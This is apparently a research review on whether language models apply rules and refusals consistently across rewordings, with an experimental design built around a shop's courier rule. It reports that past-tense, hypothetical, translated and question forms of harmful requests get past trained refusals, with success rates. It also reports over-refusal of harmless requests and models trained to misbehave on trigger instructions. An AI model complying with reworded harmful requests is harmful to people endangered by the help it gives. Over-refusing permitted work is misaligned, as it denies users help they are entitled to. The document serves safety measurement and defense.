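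Other models showed the same pattern. On average, the models classified 86 percent of the everyday sentences as obligations when "must" was added, and 64 percent when "have to" was added. "Must not" had about as much effect as "must", which is reasonable for a prohibition.

The size of the effect is partly due to the question Park and colleagues asked, which was mainly whether a sentence was "deontic", or about duty and permission. "You must take an umbrella" is deontic by its grammar, even if nobody has a duty to take one, so GPT-4o's answer is defensible. The effect persisted when they asked whether the sentence was an obligation or whether it required compliance in all cases, but those questions can also be about what the sentence claims. The comparison with people is more informative, because people evidently gave more weight to whether the duty was real.

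This result suggests how a model could fail a test of equivalent wordings, although it isn't such a test itself, because adding "must" to a sentence changes its meaning. In a shop's staff handbook, "You must keep customers' addresses private unless they agree" and "Customers' addresses stay private unless they agree" give the same instruction. A model that recognises duties mainly by their vocabulary might treat the first as a rule and the second as a description of how the shop usually works. Without the added words, GPT-4o recognised only 6 percent of sentences from a collection about duties as deontic. Combining worked examples with demonstrations of reasoning reduced the bias, but reasoning alone was less reliable, because models sometimes justified their answer by citing the word "must".

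### When the model is the grader

Many developers use one model to grade another model's responses during training. If a change of wording alters the grades, it also alters what the graded model learns, so the grader's inconsistency can pass to a model that never saw the question.

In the DeepMind experiment, training made the Gemma model's own verdicts steadier but its grading of arguments less consistent. The model graded its own arguments, so training changed the grader too. The researchers tested its grading on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated. Before training, it failed to pick a consistent winner in 33.5 percent of pairs, nearly always because its choice changed when the order was reversed. After training, this rose to 47.3 percent. When it did pick a consistent winner, it agreed with people as often as before. During training, the researchers had the model grade every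 pair in both orders and treated contradictory grades as ties. This kept preferences for a position out of the reward, but it doesn't protect against a grader that responds to the wording of its instructions.

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 185 principles for choosing between two responses, including some from Anthropic's constitution. They had Llama 3 8B apply each principle to 1,800 conversations for which people had already chosen the better response. The model's choice matched the human choice 57.8 percent of the time on average. Two of the researchers had labelled each principle positive if it described what a response should contain, or negative if it described what to avoid.

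Positive principles matched human choices more often than negative ones, with an odds ratio of 1.27. Kyrychenko and colleagues say this makes a match 27 percent more likely, but it is the odds that rise by 27 percent, not the probability. If negative principles led to a match 55 percent of the time, the odds would be 55 to 45, or 1.22. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 1.55, or a match about 61 percent of the time, which is a modest increase.

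The difference in agreement may also have little to do with whether a principle is worded positively or negatively. The researchers give the example of "Choose the response that is most reliable" and "Choose the response that is least unreliable", which would pick the same response from any pair. But they labelled existing principles rather than writing each one both ways, so the positive and negative groups differ in content. The principles with the lowest agreement included those against giving financial advice and against forming a relationship with the user, while those with the highest included caring for people holistically. A rule about financial advice is irrelevant to most conversations, so a grader that follows it will do little better than guess, whichever way the rule is worded.

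After fine-tuning, the pattern was roughly the reverse. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B on conversations about harmful requests, using principles from Anthropic's constitution. A separate copy of Llama 3 8B then compared its responses with the original model's. The trained model won about 62 percent of comparisons on avoiding aggression and on being cautious about medical advice, but about 25 percent on friendliness and on putting humanity first. The researchers suggest that specific prohibitions are easier for models to follow than abstract positive ideals.

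The content of the principles could also explain this. Training on harmful requests teaches a model to be careful, which helps with medical caution and probably makes it less friendly. Some results also go against the pattern, since the model won most comparisons on the positive principle of keeping content safe for children and did worst on a negative principle about ethical sensitivity. The two findings are compatible because one concerns a grader reading a principle in its prompt and the other concerns a model's behaviour after training. To isolate the effect of polarity, a researcher would have to have the grader judge the same pairs of responses under both "Choose the response that keeps more of the customer's details private" and "Choose the response that reveals fewer of the customer's details", and then train one model on each set of grades.

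## Do refusals hold when a forbidden request is worded differently?

Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or violence. Testing a model on other wordings of these requests shows how far its refusals generalize. The rule stays the same in these tests while the wording of the request changes, as when one caller demands Ada Rossi's street and another asks for it politely. Unlike most of the evidence on facts and moral dilemmas, these tests involve safety rules that developers have trained into models.

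### The grammar of a request

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 1 percent of harmful requests when asked directly. It complied with 88 percent when the requests were reworded as questions about the past and 20 versions of each were tried.

That change turned commands into questions as well as putting them in the past tense. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects. They started with 100 harmful commands and 100 harmless ones on related subjects, and had a language model rewrite each in seven other forms: a question in the present, past or future tense, a question in the passive voice, a statement, a hypothetical, and a version built around nouns instead of verbs. They gave each harmful request ten times to each of 16 open-weight models.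 A request counted as a failure if another model judged any of the ten answers both compliant and harmful.

All 16 models failed more often when the request was not a command. The hypothetical form caused the largest increase in every model, from 15 percentage points for Tulu 3 70B to 71 for Apertus 8B. Turning a command into a question raised the failure rate, and putting the question in the past tense raised it further. In three of the eight model families, the larger model had the bigger increase, so larger models were not reliably safer.

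Counting any failure in ten attempts makes these increases look larger than they would be for a single request. A model that gives a harmful answer 5 percent of the time has about a 40 percent chance of giving at least one harmful answer in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). For Gemma 2 2B, the increase was 60 points over ten attempts but 24 points when the model always chose its most probable next word. Ten attempts is a sensible test of whether a persistent attacker would succeed, but most users ask only once.

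### Recognising harm without refusing

A model might answer a reworded request because it no longer detects the harm, or because it detects the harm but still doesn't refuse. To find out which, Klerings and colleagues used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a model's internal activity. They averaged the activity that harmful commands produced, did the same for harmless commands, and classified each new request by which average its activity was closer to. Although the probe was built only from commands, it classified about 70 percent of requests correctly in every grammatical form.

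The researchers conclude that the models represent harm equally well however a request is worded. The probe's steady accuracy supports this, but guessing would score 50 percent, so the probe missed many cases. A probe can also detect information that the model never uses.

The researchers then looked for what else affects refusal in Gemma 2 2B. A feature is a pattern in a model's internal activity that tends to appear when the text has a particular property. They searched for features that would strengthen the model's tendency to refuse and were more active for commands than for hypotheticals. One of these, in an early layer, responds to imperative verbs.

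Gemma had answered 97 harmful requests across the seven other forms. When the researchers strengthened the imperative feature, Gemma refused all of them, whereas strengthening randomly chosen features made it refuse 18 percent. Weakening the imperative feature had a much smaller effect, with Gemma answering 8 of the 100 harmful commands, all of which it had previously refused. Features related to instructions had similar effects in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, though software generated the descriptions of these features, so the features may not be specifically about grammar.

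Grammatical form seems to change how readily Gemma refuses. Klerings and colleagues call it a necessary condition for refusal, but their results don't support so strong a claim, because without any intervention Gemma refused at least 76 of the 100 harmful requests in every form. It also refused 25 of the 100 harmless commands but only 8 of the harmless hypotheticals, and strengthening the imperative feature made it refuse about half to two-thirds of the harmless requests it had been answering. So part of the gap between forms resembles the preference for "no" in moral questions, which changed models' answers without changing their opinions.

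### Repairing refusals with more varied examples

The problem likely comes from the training data, which is public for three of the model families. Klerings and colleagues compared how often user prompts in that data ended in a command and how often in a question. Commands made up 59 to 87 percent, depending on the dataset and the stage of training. The safety examples for Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 were more balanced than the rest of their data, but the researchers suggest that the commands in the rest of the data outweighed the safety examples.

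To test this explanation, they fine-tuned three copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on a sample of Tulu 3's training data. The first copy was trained on no refusals, the second on refusals of harmful commands only, and the third on refusals of harmful requests in varied forms. Safety examples made up 1 percent of the data. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that led to at least one harmful answer in ten attempts.

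| Form of the test request | No refusals in training | Refusals of commands only | Refusals of varied forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38 | 0 | 23 |
| Statement | 27 | 5 | 7 |
| Hypothetical | 90 | 85 | 8 |
| Built around nouns | 68 | 56 | 10 |
| Question, present tense | 69 | 38 | 10 |
| Question, past tense | 86 | 58 | 10 |
| Question, future tense | 76 | 40 | 11 |
| Question, passive voice | 76 | 49 | 13 |

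In the middle column, refusals learned from commands carried over almost fully to statements, partly to questions, and hardly at all to hypotheticals. This is close to the missing experiment, in which a model would learn a rule in one wording and be tested on it in others, but it varies the wording of the request rather than the rule.

Training on varied examples cut the failure rate on hypotheticals from 85 to 8 percent, which Klerings and colleagues present as the reduction in the worst case. But the failure rate on commands rose from 0 to 23 percent, so the worst case across all eight forms fell from 85 to 23 percent. The researchers think the third copy failed more often on commands because it was trained on fewer refusals of them, while the rest of its data still taught it to follow commands. Keeping all the original refusals and adding refusals in the new forms might avoid this.

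The experiment also gives little evidence about whether the repair works on wordings outside the training set, because the researchers generated the training and test requests in the same eight forms. The third copy did about as well as the second on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions, but those tests don't measure whether a model refuses harmless requests. Klerings and colleagues present the experiment as evidence about the cause and not as a finished remedy, since any dataset will be unbalanced in some respect.

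### Is it still the same request?

A historian might ask how people committed some crime in the past, and a novelist might ask about it hypothetically. Sher and McKenzie argued in their work on framing that a speaker's choice of words is evidence of what the speaker wants. A model could therefore reasonably answer such questions more freely. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may see questions about the past as more benign. They also found that many of the answers OpenAI's o1 models gave to past-tense questions were too general to help an attacker much. Klerings and colleagues partly avoid the objection that such answers may be harmless by counting only answers judged harmful, but that depends on the judge noticing when an answer is too vague to help anyone.

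*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested four closed models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Gemini 2.5 models) and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 on 370 harmful requests. Each request appeared in its original wording and four others: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. To check whether meaning survived, the study had another model judge the rewordings. It found that 92 to 94 percent of the first three kinds kept the harmful purpose, but only 82 percent of the indirect questions did.

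Depending on the model, 5 to 13 percent of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording but a harmful answer in at least one rewording. Chance does not explain the result, because repeating the original wording five times produced no new harmful answers in the two models the researchers checked. Changes in meaning don't explain much of it either. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a harmful answer to at least one version of 27.8 percent of the requests, or 25.9 percent when the researchers excluded rewordings that had lost the harmful purpose.

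Zhou and colleagues' results conflict with those of Klerings and colleagues on hypotheticals. Indirect questions made harmful answers less common in both Gemini models and in DeepSeek-V3, whose rate fell from 18.9 to 6.8 percent, and only slightly more common in the two OpenAI models. No single rewording was the most dangerous for every model. The two tests are not directly comparable, because some of the indirect questions no longer had a harmful purpose and Zhou and colleagues collected one short answer per request instead of ten longer ones. Still, the finding that hypotheticals are always the worst form probably applies only to the open models in which it appeared.

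The tense of a request still affects how safely more recent closed models answer. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with 60 requests in English and Hausa, a West African language. Across the three models, 40 percent of answers were safe when the request was in the present tense, 15.6 percent when it was about the past and 57.2 percent when it was about the future. The three tenses ranked in the same order for each model.

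Said and Sani argue that past- and future-tense versions of a request are equally open to misuse, so a model should treat them alike. This is less convincing for their milder subjects, such as exam cheating, where someone asking how students used to cheat could well be a teacher. The models also gave unsafe answers to most present-tense requests, so the results reflect what the researchers counted as unsafe as much as the effect of tense. All three companies have since released newer models, and the results may not hold for them.

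With commercial models, it can also be unclear whether the model or a separate filter refused a request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) examined Claude Opus 5 on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The provider's filter blocked 17.4 percent of them, and the model itself refused another 6.2 percent. A filter that catches every wording of a forbidden request protects users, but it doesn't show that the model has learned a rule that generalizes.

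A model that stops refusing a reworded request doesn't always give a harmful answer, so counting only refusals can overstate the failure. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) replaced individual words in harmful requests to Qwen3.5 models. The share of explicit refusals fell by 8 to 20 percentage points, with the smallest drop in the largest model. But the share of responses that a second model judged harmful rose by less than 3 points in every case. Either the new words had made some requests less harmful, or the models had answered without giving dangerous help.

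### Refusing harmless requests that sound harmful

A model can also apply its refusals too widely. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on refusals of past-tense requests. When these refusals made up 5 percent of the training data, none of the past-tense test requests succeeded, but the model refused 22 percent of harmless requests on similar subjects, up from 3 percent before fine-tuning. When they made up 30 percent, it refused 61 percent of the harmless requests. In the study of closed models, rewording also caused new refusals of 6 to 18 percent of harmless requests.

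*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces this error to refusal triggers, harmless parts of harmful training requests that a model learns to associate with refusing. If a model sees "Can you help me" or a mention of making a video mainly in requests it must refuse, it may start refusing harmless requests that include either one. The shop's model has linked addresses with refusal, so it might not tell a caller where the shop is.

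The researchers had GPT-4o remove only the harmful content from each training request. They then took a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely refused anything and fine-tuned it on the original harmful requests paired with refusals, along with ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. Its refusal rate on the cleaned-up requests rose from 4 to 71 percent. The rate stayed at 71 percent when GPT-4o reworded the cleaned-up requests but kept all the same people, things and actions, and it fell to 45 percent when GPT-4o could drop any of those details. The mistaken refusals largely persisted after rewording because the model had tied them to the subject of the request and not just to its exact words.

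Xue and colleagues propose training the model to answer the cleaned-up requests. They compared training on 248 of these with training on about 22,000 general instruction examples, using the same refusal examples in both cases. With the general examples, the model refused 57 percent of ordinary user questions and 96 percent of school mathematics problems. With the cleaned-up requests, it refused 21 percent and 1 percent. However, it also complied with 8 percent of the harmful requests in one benchmark, compared with 1.4 percent with the general examples and 86 percent before any safety training. The researchers detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they would have missed answers that avoided the question in other words.

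The wording of the refusals used in training also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) trained models on responses to harmful requests that contained a stock refusal, an explanation of what was wrong with the request, or both. Llama 3.1 8B trained on both parts answered 39 percent of harmless requests that sounded harmful, while a copy trained on explanations alone answered 71 percent. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2 percent on one benchmark and rose from 2 to 6 percent on another. With explanations that named the particular act, the model answered 80 percent of the harmless requests, compared with 66 percent with vague explanations. A stock refusal is the same for every request, so it doesn't help the model learn which part of the request was the problem.

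*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models handling criminal-law material refused more requests when told that the work was for a lawyer or a supreme court, even though this was meant to reassure them. Out of 200 requests in the category most prone to refusals, Apertus refused 34 with the original statement about a lawyer and 57 with a paraphrase of it. It refused far fewer without any such statement, so both wordings increased refusals, though by different amounts.

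### Training for the same answer

Consistency training trains a model to respond to an altered prompt as it already responds to the plain one, so a developer doesn't have to write refusals for every possible wording. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested it in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). They placed harmful requests inside distracting text, such as instructions to play an amoral character, and kept the cases in which the model refused the plain request but answered the altered one. They then fine-tuned the model to respond to the altered prompt with the refusal it had given to the plain one.

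A second version matches the model's internal activity across the two prompts instead of its output. It penalises the squared difference in activity, but only over the identical text at the end of both prompts. The table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Test | Before training (percent) | Matching the output | Matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, ClearHarm | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |
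| Harmful requests answered, WildGuardTest | 47.2 | 8.4 | 24.0 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1 | 73.1 | 95.2 |

Matching the output nearly eliminated harmful answers on ClearHarm, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. Those two tests contained only 86 and 105 requests, so each score has a margin of error of several points. This side effect was smaller in Gemma 3 27B, where harmful answers on ClearHarm fell from 76 to 11 percent and the share of harmless XSTest requests it answered stayed at 93 percent. The researchers trained without harmless examples and expect that adding them would reduce unnecessary refusals, as it did in Xue and colleagues' experiment.

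It is less clear that consistency training beats ordinary fine-tuning on refusals. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from an older Gemini model, it answered 11.2 percent of the harmful requests in ClearHarm but 87.5 percent of the harmless ones in WildJailbreak. The main advantage of training on a model's own current answers may be that developers don't have to rewrite old examples when they change the rules.

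These experiments added text around a request but did not reword it. Matching outputs would work the same way with a reworded request, because it needs only two prompts that should get the same answer. Matching internal activity is less suitable, because two wordings may share almost no text to compare.

Some evidence suggests that the first method can carry over to new wordings. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, studied models that had learned to misbehave when a particular instruction appeared in the prompt. Paraphrases of such an instruction can also trigger the misbehaviour. The researchers trained the models to respond to prompts containing the exact instruction as they would without it, and misbehaviour also fell under paraphrased and indirect versions. Matching internal activity sometimes backfired. When the researchers used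 this method to make Gemma 3 27B less prone to distress after repeated rejection by a user, the model became more distressed and less likely to refuse harmful requests.

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to other versions of a prompt as it does to the plain one, so it can also spread the model's mistakes to those versions. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by selecting requests that the model had originally refused. They also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much. In the shop, such a model might miss the difference between "the customer has agreed" and "the customer has not agreed".

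## How can the gap be measured for a safety rule?

The missing experiment would train a model on some wordings of a rule and test it on others. Most of the methods already exist from research on forecasts, edited facts and moral verdicts. The experiment also needs a suitable rule, a set of checked wordings, a model to train and something to compare the trained model with.

### Choosing a rule

The shop's address rule is a poor choice because models' training data already includes similar rules from privacy policies. If a model withholds nearly every address before it is trained on the rule, that training can add little. A better choice is a rule that few models would follow without being told, such as "Do not name the courier to a caller unless the caller has given the order number." A shop might reasonably want this rule because a thief who knows which courier has a parcel can pose as the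 customer and redirect it.

The courier rule has no exceptions, so its contrapositive holds. A program can also easily detect breaches by searching each reply for the courier's name. Many rules in a model spec are much harder to grade. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models judge whether responses complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges' agreement was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, mostly because they interpreted the rules differently. If graders disagree about what a rule requires, a tester can't tell whether rewording the rule changed how well a model follows it.

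The tester should measure the untrained model even if the rule seems new. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, some of them about events after the model's training data ended. The untrained model often favored the false version of those events because the researchers had picked surprising news, which made the false version, in which nothing happened, more plausible.

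### Writing and checking the wordings

A test that uses only paraphrases can miss failures on logical transformations, so the set of wordings should include both. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark, changed single facts in older models, for example by giving the musician Prince a new brother. When questions used another name for the same person, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", the edited models gave the new answer at least 87 percent of the time. They did much worse on facts that followed logically from the change, such as that Prince is the new brother's sibling. With one editing method, GPT-J scored 54 percent on such questions for randomly chosen facts and 5.5 percent for facts about famous people.

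For the courier rule, the set might include these sentences:

- **Trained:** You are not permitted to name the courier to a caller who has not given the order number.
- **Held out:** You must withhold the courier's name from a caller who has not given the order number.
- **Held out:** If you may name the courier to a caller, that caller has given the order number.
- **Decoy:** If a caller has given the order number, you must name the courier.
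- **Decoy:** You are not permitted to name the courier to a caller who has not given the customer's address.

People should check that the wordings are equivalent, but they also make mistakes with contrapositives. The computer science students who solved Sanyal and colleagues' contraposed puzzles scored 0.81. The check is easier if people see one wording at a time and mark which cases it rules out. There are four cases, since the caller either has or has not given the order number, and the clerk either may or may not name the courier. Every equivalent wording rules out only the case in which the clerk may name the courier although the caller has not given the number.

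Models can help draft and screen paraphrases. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests whether models attend to a person or animal in little danger before an object about to be damaged, such as a camera in a pool. The researchers had one model rewrite each of 285 questions. Two other models then judged whether each rewrite kept the meaning, kept the details of the task, read as natural English and really changed the wording. The researchers dropped every rewrite that either judge objected to on any point, leaving 262. They read 50 of these and found that none changed the meaning. This suggests that few rewrites were faulty, but a sample of 50 could contain no errors even if 5 percent of the rewrites were faulty.

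Automatic rewriting can also fail on the most sensitive material. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), the rewriting model refused 31 of 53,966 ordinary benchmark questions, usually because of explicit language or content. It would probably refuse many more in a set of harmful requests, especially the most harmful ones. People should rewrite those requests. Another option is to assemble prompts from interchangeable parts, as *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) does in a study of social bias. Three headers, three sets of instructions, three endings and two layouts give 54 versions of each prompt, without introducing a rewriting model's tendencies.

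### Training and testing

Slocum and colleagues' training method would suit the courier rule. For each false fact, they had a model write 40,000 varied documents consistent with it, such as news articles and textbook passages. They put a tag at the start of each document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, the trained model tended to bring up the fact when answering unrelated questions. Training on varied documents made the model apply the fact more widely than training on paraphrases of a single text did.

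But a model asked for thousands of varied documents about the courier rule will eventually write "withhold the courier's name", which is supposed to be held out for the test. The tester has to search the documents for held-out forms and remove them. Holding out a whole form, such as every contrapositive, is also safer than holding out random sentences, because a random selection would leave near-copies in training. The documents should include callers who give the order number and get an answer, or the model may learn never to name a courier.

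Some wordings are harder than others, so the tester should train a second copy of the model with the trained and held-out forms swapped. If "withhold" is a harder word, both copies will do worse on it. If the model depends on the wording it was trained on, each copy will do worse on the forms left out of its training. Training each version several times with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

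The tester then needs three tests. In the recall test, the model reads equivalent wordings and decoys one at a time and says whether each states the shop's rule. In the judgment test, it reads about a clerk who named the courier to a caller and says whether the clerk was permitted to. In another version, it reads that a clerk was permitted to name the courier and says whether the caller had given the order number, which requires using the rule's contrapositive.

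In the action test, the model answers the phone with the order file open. The rule's wording is harder to vary here, because stating the rule in the prompt would test whether the model can follow a rule it has just read. The tester can instead vary the shop's instructions. One version tells the model, "Tell the caller everything you are permitted to tell them", and another, "Tell the caller everything except what you must withhold." The two instructions are equivalent, and neither contains the rule, so the model has to remember it from training. Half the callers should provide the order number, so that a model that refuses everyone fails half the test.

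Slocum and colleagues' results are a good reason to keep the tests separate. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the false law when solving physics problems, but could point out the error when asked to criticise a text that stated the law. The researchers also challenged the implanted beliefs, for example by telling the model that its recent training had included something false, or by having another model argue with it for four turns. A tester could adapt this by having a caller insist that the courier rule no longer applies. The researchers' use of probes to check whether the model represented each fact as true would be harder to adapt, because a rule isn't true or false in the same way.

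Measuring the gap requires at least two comparisons. An untrained copy of the model shows how often it would follow the rule anyway. An untrained copy with the rule in its prompt shows whether the model can pass the test when it doesn't have to remember the rule. For edited facts, Cohen and colleagues got their best results by putting the new fact in the prompt. But the prompted score isn't always an upper limit. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, prompted models often gave up a false fact when challenged, while models trained on documents usually kept it. A third copy, trained on documents about couriers that never mention the rule, would show whether the subject alone makes the model more cautious.

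### Measures

A bad model can do well on any single measure, so measuring the gap takes several. In the table, the "kept" rate is the percentage of scenarios in which the model follows the rule, and the violation rate is 100 minus that.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wording gap | Kept rate under trained wordings − kept rate under held-out wordings | A model that never follows the rule has no gap |
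| Worst-wording violation rate | Highest violation rate under any wording | Chance alone raises it as the number of wordings grows |
| Pairwise consistency | Share of pairs of wordings that get the same result in the same scenario | A model that always refuses scores 100 percent |
| Sensitivity to decoys | Share of equivalent wordings accepted − share of decoys accepted | A model can recognise the rule and still not act on it |
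| Negation Sensitivity Index | Highest endorsement rate under any framing − lowest | It doesn't show which framing raised endorsement |
| Transfer | (held-out − untrained) / (trained − untrained) | It is unstable if training changed little |

Pairwise consistency is the share of pairs of wordings in which a model either keeps the rule both times or breaks it both times, averaged over all scenarios. Suppose a model keeps the rule in one scenario under six of eight wordings. Eight wordings make 28 pairs. The model keeps the rule both times in 15 pairs and breaks it both times in one, so its consistency for that scenario is 16/28, or 57 percent.

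Elkins and Chun's Negation Sensitivity Index summarises how far moral verdicts move between "should" and "should not". Among their 16 models, it ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 to 0.86 for two of the small open models. The tester should calculate it for each scenario before averaging, because opposite movements can cancel out. When "should" became "should not", the US models' apparent support for the robbery rose steeply, while commercial models' support for the act in the medical dilemmas fell from 41 to 7 percent. Support averaged over both would change much less than the individual verdicts did.

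Elkins and Chun also add up how often a model agrees with each of two opposite statements and subtract 1. The result is zero if the model agrees with exactly one of them every time, negative if it tends to reject both, and positive if it tends to accept both. It was −0.54 for the small open models. For the courier rule, the statements should use "permitted" and "forbidden", since a model can reasonably reject both "should" and "should not".

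### Why consistency is not enough

The clearest warning about consistency scores comes from research on forecasting. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked models for the probabilities of events that happened after their training data ended. Such probabilities can be checked for logical consistency even before anyone knows the outcome. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, and two paraphrases of a question must get the same probability. The researchers tested ten such conditions.

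Small differences are inevitable, so the test counted only violations at least as severe as giving 50 percent to one event and 60 percent to its opposite. Even so, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58 percent of the negation checks and 56 percent of the paraphrase checks on questions from prediction markets.

A forecaster that answered "50 percent" to every question would pass both checks, but its answers would be uninformative. Similarly, a model that refuses every request would look consistent on a safety rule, and only decoys and permitted cases can expose the problem. Paleka and colleagues also built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy a chosen check. It became more consistent on that check, but its consistency on the others and its accuracy did not reliably improve. So a developer who trains a model for consistency should test it on kinds of rewording that the training didn't include.

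Their scoring method is also useful, because it treats the same gap as more serious near 0 or 100 percent. It measures the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the model's inconsistent probabilities. If the model gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, the score is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 to a statement and its negation, the inconsistency score is about 0.01. If it assigns 0.89 and 0.01, the score is about 0.057, although both pairs miss the correct total of 1 by 0.1. A gap in violation rates also matters more when one rate is close to zero. A rewording that raises violations from 45 to 55 percent makes a bad model slightly worse, but one that raises them from 1 to 11 percent multiplies them by eleven. A tester should therefore report both rates and the gap between them.

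### A worked example

The following figures are invented. A tester runs the action test on 200 independent scenarios in which the caller has not given the order number, and gets these kept rates:

| Model | Trained wordings (percent) | Held-out wordings (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40 | 40 |
| Untrained, with the rule in the prompt | 98 | 95 |
| Fine-tuned | 96 | 81 |

The fine-tuned model's wording gap is 96 − 81 = 15 percentage points. Its transfer is (81 − 40) / (96 − 40) = 0.73, so about three quarters of the improvement from training carried over to wordings the model had never seen. The model with the rule in its prompt has a gap of 3 points, so perhaps 3 of the 15 points come from the held-out wordings being harder. The other 12 probably come from how the fine-tuned model learned or recalled the rule.

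The standard error of the 81 percent rate is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 200), or about 2.8 percentage points, so the true rate probably lies between 75 and 87 percent. Transfer also depends on the other two rates. If the three samples are independent, the standard error of transfer is about 0.055, which gives a range of roughly 0.62 to 0.84.

The same calculation shows why the rule should be new to the model. If the untrained model followed the rule 90 percent of the time, and the fine-tuned model followed it 96 percent of the time under trained wordings and 93 percent under held-out wordings, transfer would be 3/6, or 0.5. The standard error would be about 0.37, so the result would be compatible with anything from no transfer to complete transfer.

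The test also needs to include callers who did give the number. If the model withheld the courier's name from 2 percent of these callers before fine-tuning and 30 percent after, part of its apparent success would be general caution about couriers.

### How much could be chance?

A safety team will care most about the violation rate under the worst wording, but chance can easily inflate it. Suppose a model breaks the rule 5 percent of the time under each of eight wordings. If a tester tries each wording 100 times, the worst of the eight will on average show a violation rate of about 8 percent and the best about 2 percent, by chance alone. A careless tester would wrongly report a dangerous wording and a 6-point spread.

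One remedy is to find the worst wording on half the scenarios and measure its violation rate on the other half. The second measurement is unbiased because luck in the first half doesn't affect it. Another remedy is to simulate how large the spread would be if wording had no effect, as Elkins and Chun did for their index. Subtracting the spread expected by chance reduced the index for Gemini 3 Flash from 0.18 to 0.07. Chance alone was still unlikely to explain the original index, because none of their 2,000 simulations produced one as high.

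Resampling shows how uncertain the worst rate is. The tester draws 200 scenarios at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all the results for each scenario together. The tester then finds the worst wording again in the new sample, records its violation rate, and repeats the process thousands of times. Klerings and colleagues used 10,000 resamples when they compared commands with other grammatical forms. Fixing the worst wording in advance would ignore the possibility that another wording is really the worst. But resampling doesn't remove the upward bias, because choosing the highest rate in each new sample still favors wordings that did badly by chance. The bias hardly matters for increases as large as the 15 to 71 points Klerings and colleagues found, but it could account for all of a 3-point increase.

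Repeated runs of the same prompt are also necessary, because only comparing repeats with rewordings can distinguish a model that answers at random from one that is sensitive to wording. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, asked four small models 40 questions about their values, ten times each in identical wording. GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every question, so a changed answer after rewording would have been little evidence of sensitivity to wording. Mistral 7B never changed its answers across repeats, but after small changes to the prompt, its answers matched the original ones only about 21 percent of the time.

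But more runs don't make up for too few scenarios. Ten wordings of 200 scenarios give 2,000 results, but if one scenario is unusually tempting, the model may break the rule in all ten versions, so those results aren't independent. In the paraphrase check in *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Jev 1.13, a model that only picks between options, chose the person or animal 78.6 percent of the time with the original questions and 73.0 percent with the paraphrases. Treating its 1,048 answers to each set as independent would give a change of between −9 and −2 points, which would suggest a real effect. But the questions came from only 34 basic situations, and when the researchers resampled whole situations, the range was −22 to +10 points, which includes zero.

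None of the four models checked showed a reliable change, and this conclusion is rightly limited to the kind of rewrites tested. For Jev, the range is so wide that the result is equally compatible with no effect and a very large one.

### Errors in format and grading

Forcing a model to choose from fixed answers can make it appear to violate a rule when it hasn't. In Elkins and Chun's agree-or-disagree test, 38 percent of the apparent endorsements that people read were not endorsements. A tester can avoid much of this error by letting the model answer freely and grading what it says or does.

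Free-form answers need a grader, and an automated one can reintroduce the same error. Elkins and Chun tried GPT-4o mini in place of their human readers. It matched the readers' labels 81 percent of the time, but it never labelled a response as uncertain or as a refusal, although the readers had put 23 of the 198 responses in those categories. A newer model, GPT-5 mini, sorted every response into support or opposition. A grader can therefore have a high overall agreement rate and still miss the answers that matter in a test of refusals.

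Graders can also be biased toward one label. Klerings and colleagues compared their automated judge with human labels on 120 responses and found ten disagreements. In nine of them, the judge labeled the response a refusal and the person labeled it compliance. Errors like these make a model look safer than it is, and if they are more common under some wordings than others, they also distort the measured gap between wordings.

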